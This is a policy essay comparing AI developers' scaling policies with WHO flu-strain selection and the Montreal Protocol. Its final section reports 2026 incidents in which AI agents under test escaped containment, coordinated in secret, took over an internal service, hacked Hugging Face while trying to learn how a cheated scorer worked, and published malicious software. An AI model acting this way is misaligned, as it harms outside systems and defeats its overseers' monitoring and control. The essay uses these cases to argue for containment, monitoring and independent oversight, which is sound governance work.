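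Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first reason Anthropic gives is competition. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show its own risks to be contained. The first promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

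| Company | First policy | Later promise about training | Later promise about release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023; July 2026) | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay only if it is well ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Keep at least the ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help to make weapons; the same conditional delay |
| OpenAI (2023; April 2025) | No further development above "high", no release above "medium" | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Safeguards before release for High and Critical models |
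| Google DeepMind (2024; September 2025) | Hold development or release, or test more precisely, if safeguards are late | Stronger security for models that reach a critical level | An approved safety case for models that reach a critical level |

Under these policies, the companies promise to measure a model during or after training and then act on the result, whereas the standing body would set requirements before pretraining. All three policies now also include some form of exception for when rivals do less. The companies could each wait for another to move first, even if all would accept the same rule.

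### Rewritten when they bind

Critics think these revisions show that a promise to oneself is worthless. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now disregard safety commitments from any AI company. The critics argue that a company accepts a trigger when it is far away and requires nothing of the company. As the trigger gets closer, the company learns how burdensome the promised action will be, and by then it can also change the wording.

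The dates support this to some extent. Anthropic's Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company activated ASL-3 eight days later. On 10 February 2026 it stated that its newest model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which would have required a documented case that the risk of a model pursuing its own goals was under control. But Anthropic (2026) added that ruling out the threshold was becoming difficult and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The company wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher safety levels.

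Anthropic dropped the pledge because of a problem it had foreseen from the start but had not yet met. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, already had an exception for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, and its second widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others race ahead, has not arisen.

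### Revised because people learned

In defence of these changes, nobody had written such a policy before, so the first attempt was unlikely to be right. Some of the changes look like ordinary learning. Anthropic originally promised a full set of evaluations every three months. It finished one set three days late, found that the schedule led to frequent tests rather than good ones, and extended the interval to six months. It had also promised a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, then found that the science of evaluation was not precise enough to justify so exact a number.

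In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, defend dropping the pause, though they say their first reaction was rather negative. They argue that Anthropic had three choices: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. The second would have given the company a reason to understate the danger of its models. The old thresholds already gave it such a reason, because declaring that a model had crossed one would have triggered very costly safeguards. Williams and Freund prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not have kept. They still think that losing the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weakening without the new duties.

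Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some that only its staff use. Since April 2026, a trust that oversees the company has been able to demand an outside review. But the company still sets its own goals and mostly assesses its own work.

The record fits neither explanation perfectly. If companies were only escaping their promises, every change would loosen a promise just before a trigger. If they were only learning, they would tighten some promises and loosen others, at times unrelated to the triggers. Changes to testing methods and reporting included both tightening and loosening. But companies mostly loosened the most expensive promises, which were to stop work and to defend model weights against states, and Anthropic made its changes as its models approached the thresholds.

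In those cases, the company learned mainly about politics and cost. A sensible company would act on that information, but it is not information about the hazard. An outsider who had relied on the pledge is no better off for knowing that the company's reasons were sincere.

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a new model, and it held back some training. Fortune (2026) called this the company's first such pause for safety reasons. A company can therefore act on a trigger it set for itself, though OpenAI also judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough. That month OpenAI also announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise its framework again, this time to add stronger safeguards throughout training.

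Anthropic, meanwhile, slowed down without a trigger. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In November the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic was evidently still willing to pause after dropping the pledge. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can resume whenever it chooses, so nobody else can plan around the pause.

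### How the AI triggers compare

Compared with WHO's 2009 pandemic trigger, which WHO could check by counting countries, the AI triggers are weakest on definition and judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed three times since the start of 2026. It can now be met in two ways, one of which requires AI progress to run at about twice the rate expected without much help from AI. METR's estimate for October 2026 was also about double, but it used a different baseline, and its interval was in any case too wide to show whether the threshold had been met.

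In each case, the company that would have to stop judges whether the condition for stopping has been met. WHO's critics in 2009 objected to advisers with links to manufacturers, whereas here the AI developer itself decides. The stated actions have also become vaguer. Anthropic used to list specific controls for each level but now mostly asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, because it found lists too rigid. This leaves room for better safeguards than anyone could have named in advance, but makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has failed to meet its commitment.

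Standing down is easier for AI companies, perhaps too easy. A company can resume training the day it decides that its safeguards are sufficient, whereas Britain could not return vaccine that GSK had contracted to supply. The difference is that Britain had a contract with another party and the AI company does not. Laws in some places now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but OpenAI covers its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, separately from its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic has a similar arrangement. The voluntary documents can go further than the law, but the companies can still rewrite them on their own.

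A standing body could repair some of this without forecasting anything. It could define a few triggers in fields where measurement is reasonably good, such as hacking, and have someone other than the developer decide when a model has met them. It could also set in advance the dates when the definitions may change, and keep the old definition in force for any model already in training. WHO did lasting damage to its reputation by editing a web page a month before it declared a pandemic, even though the edit changed no rule. In 2013 it replaced its six pandemic phases while no pandemic was under way and no contract was about to take effect, and hardly anyone objected.

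Anthropic writes in its current policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for such a law, including a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. He suggested 60 to 90 days for the law, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself while its competitors are not required to wait.

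## Who decides, and why anyone follows

Amodei wants a law because a company that binds only itself can fall behind its rivals. No law has ever backed the WHO experts' recommendations, yet nearly every regulator and manufacturer follows them. The sixth premise is that regulators and producers would also follow an AI body, so it matters why they follow WHO.

### How advice becomes law

WHO's constitution lets member states adopt binding regulations on the safety and potency of vaccines in international trade, but for strain selection they have relied on recommendations. National and regional regulators make the strain choices binding. In the United States, a flu vaccine must contain strains selected by the FDA, the television station KEYT reported.

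In 2026 WHO's list became official in two of the largest markets within a month of its announcement on 27 February. On 12 March the FDA's outside advisers voted 7–0 for the egg-based strains and 7–0 for the others, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes 191st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). Two weeks later, experts from the EU's member states concluded that WHO's recommendation "should be followed", according to the European Medicines Agency's *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026). That document also lists the exact viruses that manufacturers may use. Both egg-grown H3N2 viruses on the list come from a Michigan sample rather than the Darwin virus that WHO named, which is permitted because WHO asks only for a virus "like" the one it names.

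### Why nobody chooses a different strain

Regulators follow the list partly because their own scientists help to write it, so a regulator has usually seen the evidence by the time it formally considers the list. The FDA runs one of the four Essential Regulatory Laboratories, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is one of the seven Collaborating Centres. Rebecca Kondor of the CDC was one of nine advisers at WHO's February meeting, and two weeks later she presented the global virus data to the FDA's committee. A scientist from the London Collaborating Centre did the same for the European experts.

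Manufacturers follow the list because they need one specification. A company that used another strain could not sell its vaccine in the United States and would have no reagents for measuring the vaccine's strength. Companies also commit early. Before the FDA's 2026 meeting, the advocacy group Vaccinate Your Family warned that it would be "nearly impossible" for production to adapt to new guidance, according to CIDRAP's *FDA vaccine advisers to meet to recommend strains for fall flu shots*. Companies don't lose market share by following the list, since their competitors have to use the same strains.

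A good match also helps everyone. Patients are less likely to fall ill, health ministries get more for their money, and manufacturers sell more vaccine if the public trusts it. These groups may disagree about dates or which strains grow well, but they all want a good match. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. When all the parties want to make the same choice, a credible announcement is often enough to get them to do so.

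Regulators and manufacturers follow WHO's advice more slowly when it is harder to carry out. Since September 2023 WHO has held that vaccines no longer need a B/Yamagata strain, and in February 2025 it urged manufacturers to drop the strain "as soon as possible". In March 2026 the EU's experts still had to specify a B/Yamagata strain for places that had not finished switching to vaccines without one. Replacing one strain with another is routine under an existing licence, but changing the number of strains can require new regulatory work. The FDA's advisers acknowledged a similar obstacle when they discussed putting two H3N2 strains in future vaccines.

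### What American disengagement changed

In late February 2025, just before WHO announced its strains for the northern hemisphere, the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled the FDA advisers' 13 March meeting. This alarmed many experts, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Cancels FDA Vaccine Advisers Meeting* pointed out that the FDA can recommend strains without its advisers.

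Officials from the FDA, the CDC and the Department of Defense met on 13 March instead. The meeting lasted an hour and a half, ending 55 minutes early, and the officials chose the same strains as WHO, according to Regulatory Focus, a trade publication. In *Influenza Vaccine Composition for the 2025-2026 U.S. Influenza Season*, the FDA said it expected no effect on the timing or supply of vaccine. So the cancellation apparently made no difference to the vaccine, but the public lost the chance to hear outside experts question the officials. That would have mattered more in a year with a difficult choice, such as 2019. The committee met again in 2026, and three members of the public spoke.

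The US withdrawal from WHO could have done more damage. The United States stopped its funding and withdrew its staff over the year before the withdrawal became complete on 22 January 2026, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reported a statement by the Infectious Diseases Society of America that the country would no longer take part in GISRS.

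That prediction was wrong, at least for the next meeting. CDC scientists took an active part in the February 2025 selection, and in February 2026 they joined by video while about 50 colleagues met in Istanbul. The American government told NPR that the scientists would provide only technical expertise and data, and that this did not change its position on WHO (*Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table*, 2026). In its report on the meeting, WHO still listed the CDC as a Collaborating Centre and directed manufacturers to the FDA for reagents. WHO invited its Collaborating Centres to the September meeting as usual, but CIDRAP's account does not mention whether American officials attended.

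The loss of funding had a clearer effect. WHO pays to ship virus samples between laboratories, and shipments fell in 2025 when its largest funder stopped paying. Many wealthier countries then covered their own shipping, so WHO could spend its money on samples from poorer countries. According to WHO, laboratories eventually shared more viruses than before.

Dan Jernigan, who led the CDC's centre for emerging and zoonotic infectious diseases from 2023 to 2025, told NPR that the recovery did not mean things were back to normal. He also feared that a country attending only by video would have less say in the choice of strains. That did not happen in February. The list included subclade K, which had caused many American cases, and a virus from Pennsylvania that the CDC had analysed.

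GISRS kept its American laboratories after the United States left the WHO, because the country cannot get the world's influenza viruses any other way. Only a year has passed, however, which is little evidence that they will stay. The United States would probably have less reason to stay in an AI body, because American companies build most of the leading AI models, whereas new influenza variants can appear anywhere. The American government can ask those companies for access directly, so it would lose much less by leaving.

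### Samples, money, law and independence in AI

A national laboratory gets its viruses from patients, who have no reason to hide them. By contrast, only the developer has a frontier model before release, and it may keep its strongest models unreleased for months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside testers have mostly worked through external interfaces shortly before release. This tells them little about how the company uses its models internally. Charnock and colleagues want independent assessors to have the kind of access an employee has to systems, staff and documents. The assessors would start by examining how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits them to do, and how well aligned its models are.

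The heads of several frontier companies have recently committed to hosting such assessors. This would be the nearest AI equivalent to a steady supply of virus samples, but a company that invites assessors in can usually ask them to leave. AI developers always have the kind of leverage that Indonesia showed in 2007 as the owner of virus samples.

Incentives differ even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs a developer $50 million and prevents $400 million of expected harm. If 5% of that harm would have fallen on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, the safeguard saves the developer only $20 million. It is worth eight times its cost to society and less than half its cost to the company. The developer would pay for it voluntarily only if:

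share of harm borne by the developer × 400 > 50, so share > 12.5%

Stricter liability could raise that share. A developer that postpones a release to finish a safeguard may also lose customers to rivals, which makes the problem worse. A vaccine manufacturer has nearly the opposite incentive. Adopting a new strain takes some weeks of work, but the manufacturer cannot sell the vaccine without that strain.

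A body that only recommended AI safety measures would therefore need a regulator to do what the FDA does. Contracts are a partial substitute. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with them but concedes that a contract binds a laboratory least when it matters most. A company told to stop years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The paper treats contracts as a way to build expertise while legislators write a law, which seems the right use for them.

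Independence is hard to achieve in both fields. Four of the nine advisers at WHO's February 2026 meeting declared outside funding for their research units, much of it from vaccine manufacturers or their international federation. The federation pays laboratories in London and Melbourne to isolate viruses in eggs. WHO disclosed these interests to everyone at the meeting, decided they did not conflict with its purpose and let all four advisers serve.

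That is tolerable for influenza because every manufacturer has to use the same strains, so a company gains little by pushing for a particular one, except perhaps one that grows well. An AI expert with ties to a developer could favour a requirement that the developer already meets and its rivals don't. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and may worry about not getting the next model if they publish a harsh finding. Disclosure would be too weak a safeguard for AI, and the body would need its own funding and a legal right to test.

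### Bodies that already do part of the work

Several institutions each perform one or two of WHO's functions for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models, mostly by agreement with the developers. Both belong to an international network that governments launched in November 2024 and later renamed to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Its members run joint tests to find out why the same model gets different results when different testers evaluate it, much as influenza laboratories do with shared reagents.

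The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the scientific evidence for governments and by design does not recommend policies. The United Nations has its own 40-member scientific panel, which the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies with substantial legal powers over developers.

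| Body | What it can do | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | Test models, mostly with the developer's consent | None fixed |
| International network of institutes | Run joint tests and compare methods | None fixed |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise evidence without recommending policy | About yearly, with shorter updates |
| UN scientific panel | Summarise evidence on non-military AI, without prescribing policy | Yearly, with up to two updates to the General Assembly |
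| EU AI Office | Demand information, evaluate models and enforce the AI Act | Developers update their reports on leading models at least every six months |

Together, these bodies can measure, assess and compel, but no single process connects these three functions. Nobody turns the findings of the AI institutes or the scientific reports into a list of required safeguards.

The EU comes closest to regulating before training. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate the computation before a large pretraining run begins, so the notice can come before training. The duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of that run, which the Commission's guidelines define as the beginning of the model's lifecycle.

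The code of practice adds detail for companies that sign it. They must write a safety framework, protect the model's weights, and run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, which might depend on time, computation or the stage of training. They must complete the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market and report on it to the AI Office by then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

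Neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to get approval before training. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and most of its safeguards, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. A standing body could use these powers, but it would have to supply the list of requirements itself.

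### State laws and federal pressure

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their published safety frameworks every year and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also covers unreleased models. By default, developers must send the state's emergency office a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California therefore gets more regular information about such models than most governments do, though the developers write the summaries.

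SB 53's yearly review of definitions is the clause most like WHO's timetable. The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department only recommends, as WHO does. California's legislature has to pass a bill to change the definitions, whereas the FDA can act within weeks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July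 2026).

These laws mostly require developers to describe their safeguards, not to adopt particular ones. But the differences between the laws could help a standing body, because a company that must report an incident within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another has a reason to want a single rule. If several governments accepted one specification, developers might support it for the same reason that vaccine manufacturers support the WHO's list.

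The federal government has been less predictable. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said expressly that it did not create a licence. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

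The government can evidently hold back a finished model, but a developer can hardly prepare for requirements that nobody has published. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. WHO, by contrast, publishes its laboratory results and reasons with each list. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests and adjust a filter, but much too short to secure a data centre.

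### Proposals for approval before training

Some researchers want governments to intervene earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual path. At first, companies would notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

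Belfield wrote that only a few companies could carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year, which would fit a twice-yearly meeting well. But this assumes, as he says, that progress will keep coming mainly from more training computation. Reasoning models and frequent further training have already weakened that assumption.

*Certified Safe* (2024) gives a fuller procedure, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types:

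1. Before training, the developer describes the model, the timetable and its estimates of how capabilities will progress. The regulator checks the agreed safety and security measures, then authorises training.
2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for deployment, and the developer plans an experiment to show that it meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions for deploying it and the safeguards that must continue afterwards.

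This order suits the lead times, because slow security work comes first and quicker misuse safeguards come later. The aviation comparison is less convincing. The proposal supports it by saying that only two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the proposal's publication in 2024, but a collision over Washington killed 67 people the following January. More importantly, aviation regulators can base their requirements on decades of crashes, and *Certified Safe* itself lists writing a complete set of requirements for AI, and finding reliable experiments to test them, among its main difficulties.

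Critics of approval worry that the largest companies would capture the regulator and use it against smaller ones. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes several protections for a similar regulator: waiting periods before staff can move between the regulator and the industry, panels with members from different groups, in-house technical experts, and lighter duties for smaller developers. Most people who understand frontier training work for the developers, so waiting periods could leave the regulator short of expertise. It would therefore also have to pay well and train its own staff.

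Delay is a more serious objection. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to reject a new drug. After the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days. An AI regulator might also become slower after every accident, and a 180-day wait would be twice as long as downloadable models take to catch up with closed ones.

Belfield replies that companies plan frontier runs well in advance and already assess their risks, so sharing the assessment adds little work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a related scheme for registering research plans and suggests automating the first check, so that people review only suspicious plans. It acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict. A standing body could also reduce delay by publishing its requirements months ahead. Developers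 could then prepare for them, as vaccine manufacturers do, and the regulator would only have to check the result. This works for large planned runs but not for a model that its developer updates every night.

A developer might also evade the rule by using a model internally without permission, keeping a training run just below the threshold or moving to another country. *Certified Safe* recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Belfield would make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance and let only countries with a certified system of regulation import them. These measures would deter a company that needs tens of thousands of new chips, but would do little about one that already has them or finds a method that needs fewer. An approval rule based on computation can achieve less as developers need less computation to reach a dangerous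 ability.

### Binding revisions under the Montreal Protocol

The sixth premise fails for AI if the body can only make recommendations, because developers have too much to gain by ignoring them and regulators have no habit of adopting them. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better model for this part of the design because its scheduled reviews can lead to binding changes.

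The treaty's members must reassess its controls at least every four years, using reports from scientific and technical panels. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Such an adjustment normally binds every member six months after official notice, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it. Members originally agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to phase out these CFCs by 2000, and two years later industrial countries moved their own deadline to 1996.

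An AI law could make the same distinction. The legislature would decide which hazards and types of safeguard the body may regulate, and the body could tighten its requirements on a schedule. Regulating a new type of hazard would need the legislature's approval. The treaty's panels also examine whether substitutes for a chemical exist, and members can exempt essential uses that have no substitute. WHO's experts similarly check whether a suitable candidate virus exists.

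The treaty dealt with evasion by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and a fund helped poorer members pay to comply. Both measures gave countries a reason to join even if they cared little about the ozone layer. Restrictions on chip exports might play a similar part for AI, though customs officers can stop a tank of CFCs more easily than a copy of a model's weights. Members could also calculate how much ozone a tonne of each chemical would destroy, which gave them a common unit for the limits. An AI body with the same legal powers would lack a common unit for many of its limits.

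## A trial run: a twice-yearly AI safety meeting in 2026

A body with the Montreal Protocol's power to bind its members would still have to choose the right requirements. The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how well it might have chosen. Suppose a standing AI body had met on 27 February 2026, the day WHO announced its northern hemisphere vaccine strains, and had set requirements for every frontier model that developers trained or tested from 1 July. Developers would have had four months to prepare. Within two weeks of 1 July, AI agents under test had broken into another company's computers.

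### What the body could have read in February

Hacking would have been high on the agenda. In November 2025 Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a group that the company believed was backed by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude into attacking about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. A month later Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk. The company intended to train its models to handle harmful requests safely, add several layers of safeguards and set up an advisory group that included experienced defenders. Both accounts were mainly about people misusing a model.

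Other documents placed the danger earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that an agent could do harm during training or while only the developer's staff were using it, and that tests before release would not catch this. It pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens need strong security long before anyone uses their work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommended managing risks before the final training run, when doing so is least burdensome. OpenAI had reported a minor case, which it judged harmless, in September 2024. When the target of a hacking exercise failed to start, the o1 model used a misconfigured part of the test system to start a fresh copy and get the answer.

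The companies' policies covered measuring models in much more detail than containing them. METR (2025) listed a timetable for evaluations, including some during training, as a common element of these policies. But evaluating a model during training does not protect outsiders from harm during the evaluation. OpenAI promised safeguards during development only for models that reached its Critical level, and none had yet done so.

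A careful committee could therefore have identified the right hazard in February, but only by giving a few general warnings as much weight as a recent, well-documented espionage campaign. It would also have lacked the best evidence, because Anthropic did not discover until August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January. The evidence was in the company's records, but nobody had noticed it, just as a new influenza variant can go unnoticed in a stored sample that nobody has sequenced.

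### What happened

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble there began during training in May, when agents that needed missing files started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the service. The responders closed the routes they knew of. Hacking tests resumed two days later, and by 8 July agents had found another way out.

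Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran code on 41 of its servers and obtained some internal data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

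Many of these agents were working on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

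OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. It found the January case in a later search. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a test environment built by an outside partner was connected to the internet by mistake. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

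Other testers had similar problems. Meta said one of its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

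In response, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also halted for two weeks reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes another agent's escape a month later. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

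On 18 November OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they do in research. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

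### Whether a February requirement would have worked

Suppose that, from 1 July, the body had required developers to isolate every training run and test in which an agent could execute code. The table shows, for each event, whether this requirement would have named the right hazard, come into force in time and applied to testing.

| Event | Right hazard? | In force in time? | Applied to testing? |
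|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter real systems, from January | Yes | Not for the cases in January and April | Yes, if it bound outside test partners |
| OpenAI agents first reach the internet, May and June | Yes | No | Yes, and to training |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes, by about a week | Yes |
| Claude acts without authorisation in a British test, reported in August | Partly, since testers had allowed internet access | Unclear | Only if it bound government testers |
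| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot, September | Yes | Yes | Yes, and to training |

A requirement that began at release would have covered none of these events. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In the hacking tests, the testers had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Yet in May 2026, the risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to its released models, and only in some cases to models used internally.

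A rule that only required companies to isolate their tests might have changed nothing, because both companies thought they had done so. In Claude's case, a simple check could have found the open connection, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI's case was harder because its agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about, and an inspector could easily have missed them too. A useful rule would therefore have required more than one barrier, regular attempts by someone else to break out, and monitoring in case the barriers failed.

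The requirement would also have needed a rule about when to stop tests. On 5 July, four days after the requirement took effect, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service. Tests resumed on 7 July, before the people in charge understood that the agents were communicating. If the rule had kept tests paused until an independent reviewer understood what had happened, the observations from May might have reached the right people before the attack, though a hurried reviewer could have made the same mistake.

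Four months would probably have been enough time to prepare. OpenAI strengthened its controls in about ten weeks, from its disclosure in July to the end of its second pause, though it could move that fast partly because it had stopped so much other work. The September escape shows that a developer can tighten its isolation considerably and still miss a gap. Monitoring caught that escape within minutes, whereas in July the agents had been out for eleven days before OpenAI's investigation began.

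### Choices that would have missed

It is easy to credit the body with choosing containment now that everyone knows what happened. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* is by one of the people who investigated the incident with METR. If the attack surprised a specialist in August, a committee could hardly have foreseen it in February. From the documents it had, the body could just as plausibly have required:

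- better detection of state-backed hackers among a model's users, in response to the espionage campaign;
- stronger filters on requests for help with hacking;
- more thorough biology evaluations, since Anthropic's quick tests had become inconclusive;
- protection of model weights against theft by governments;
- independent hacking tests before every major release.

None of these would have prevented the break-ins. The first two apply to ordinary users, and testers would have switched the filters off. The incidents didn't involve biology or foreign spies. Independent hacking tests might even have made matters worse, because every extra test in a badly isolated environment gives an agent another chance to get out. The British case happened at the kind of institute that would have run such tests.

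If the body had picked three of these six requirements at random, counting containment as the sixth, it would have had a 50% chance of including containment. The other requirements would still have been useful, since people do misuse released models and governments do steal secrets. But if the body had spent its first meeting on them, it would have looked badly out of touch by August.

The committee could have done better than chance by looking for protections useful against many hazards, as the earlier calculations recommend for slow measures. METR had warned in 2025 about agents that might sabotage research, copy their own weights or recruit human supporters, while the agents in July were trying to pass a test. Isolation would have been a sensible precaution against all of these, so the committee would have had good reason to put containment near the top of its list without foreseeing the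 attack.

### When to fix each requirement

The incidents suggest that a body should set some requirements before training, set others once it has measurements of the trained model, and write a third group in advance that takes effect when a trigger occurs.

| Fix before training | Wait for measurements | Prepare, then activate by a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation with several barriers, which outsiders try to break | How strong the filters against hacking must be | Stricter isolation and monitoring for a model that may have Critical hacking ability |
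| Monitoring and a quick way to stop any run | Who may use the model first | A halt after an escape, with independent approval to resume |
| Complete test records and prompt reports of escapes | Whether the model respects limits well enough for release | A search of old test records after another developer reports an incident |

The requirements in the left-hand column do not depend on the exact hazard. OpenAI's *Control Room*, for example, describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. It works the same way whether an agent is cheating on a test or attacking a bank. Stopping a model was less dependable before this system existed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed in September.

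Keeping records takes fewer resources than monitoring. Anthropic could find its old incidents only because it had kept records, and its final search covered about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored, so developers would have to budget for it before training starts.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A body could specify well in advance what this documentation must cover. The developer would then supply the evidence for its model, possibly several times during training.

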